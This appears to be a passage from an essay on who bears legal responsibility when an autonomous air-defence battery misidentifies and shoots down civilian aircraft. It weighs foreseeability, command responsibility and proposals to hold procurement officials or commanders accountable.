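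That depends on what counts as the same failure. If the battery shoots down a helicopter in fog and, a week later, a light aeroplane in heavy rain, the commander may call the second error unforeseeable. An investigator may see the same error both times, because the battery misidentifies aircraft when its camera is blurred. Blycha and colleagues support the investigator, arguing from civil law that a harm is foreseeable if its general kind is, even when the exact way it happens is not. On this view, whoever deploys an AI agent cannot use its unpredictability as an excuse, because that unpredictability is part of the known risk. But civil law decides who pays damages, and criminal courts, which can send people to prison, usually want more evidence of personal fault.

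Command responsibility also doesn't fit machines well, because it concerns crimes by subordinates. A battery has no criminal intent, so when it kills civilians by mistake, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Miller is in effect proposing that armies judge commanders by the same standard of care, and courts might not do the same.

Corn would shift the doctrine towards the officials who buy and approve weapons, making them criminally responsible if a weapon causes a violation of the law that a proper review should have foreseen. He reasons that a commander trains soldiers and shapes how they behave, but has almost no influence over how a finished weapon makes decisions. He concedes that the doctrine would have to change, since procurement officials rarely command anyone. His proposal would work well for a programming error that testers missed through carelessness, but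 poorly if the officials had approved the battery for closed airspace and a commander then moved it beside a flying club.

### A commander who granted too much discretion

Suppose the commander sets the battery to "weapons free", although the club flies on most evenings, and the battery shoots down a light aeroplane labelled "unknown". The order permitted the shot, and the commander could have learned about the club from a phone call, so there is no responsibility gap. Prosecutors could ask whether the commander took the precautions the law requires. If the battery had killed a friendly helicopter crew instead, the case would more likely come under military discipline than the law of war.

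If superiors gave the commander a false error rate, Miller thinks the blame may shift to them, unless the commander should have known the figure was wrong. A commander who stayed within what honest tests supported, and whose battery then failed in a new way, has done nothing wrong yet. But using the same order the following night, before anyone has looked at the records, would be hard to defend.

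An operator who needed eight seconds to stop a gun that fired every two seconds could not have prevented the next four shots, even though operators are the easiest people to blame because they were at the console. The commander chose to rely on that operator instead of an automatic hold.

Luck also affects who faces an inquiry. Two commanders may give their batteries the same excessive discretion on the same night, but a light aeroplane may fly within range of only one battery. If the army corrects only the commander whose battery hit something, the other will probably issue the same order again.
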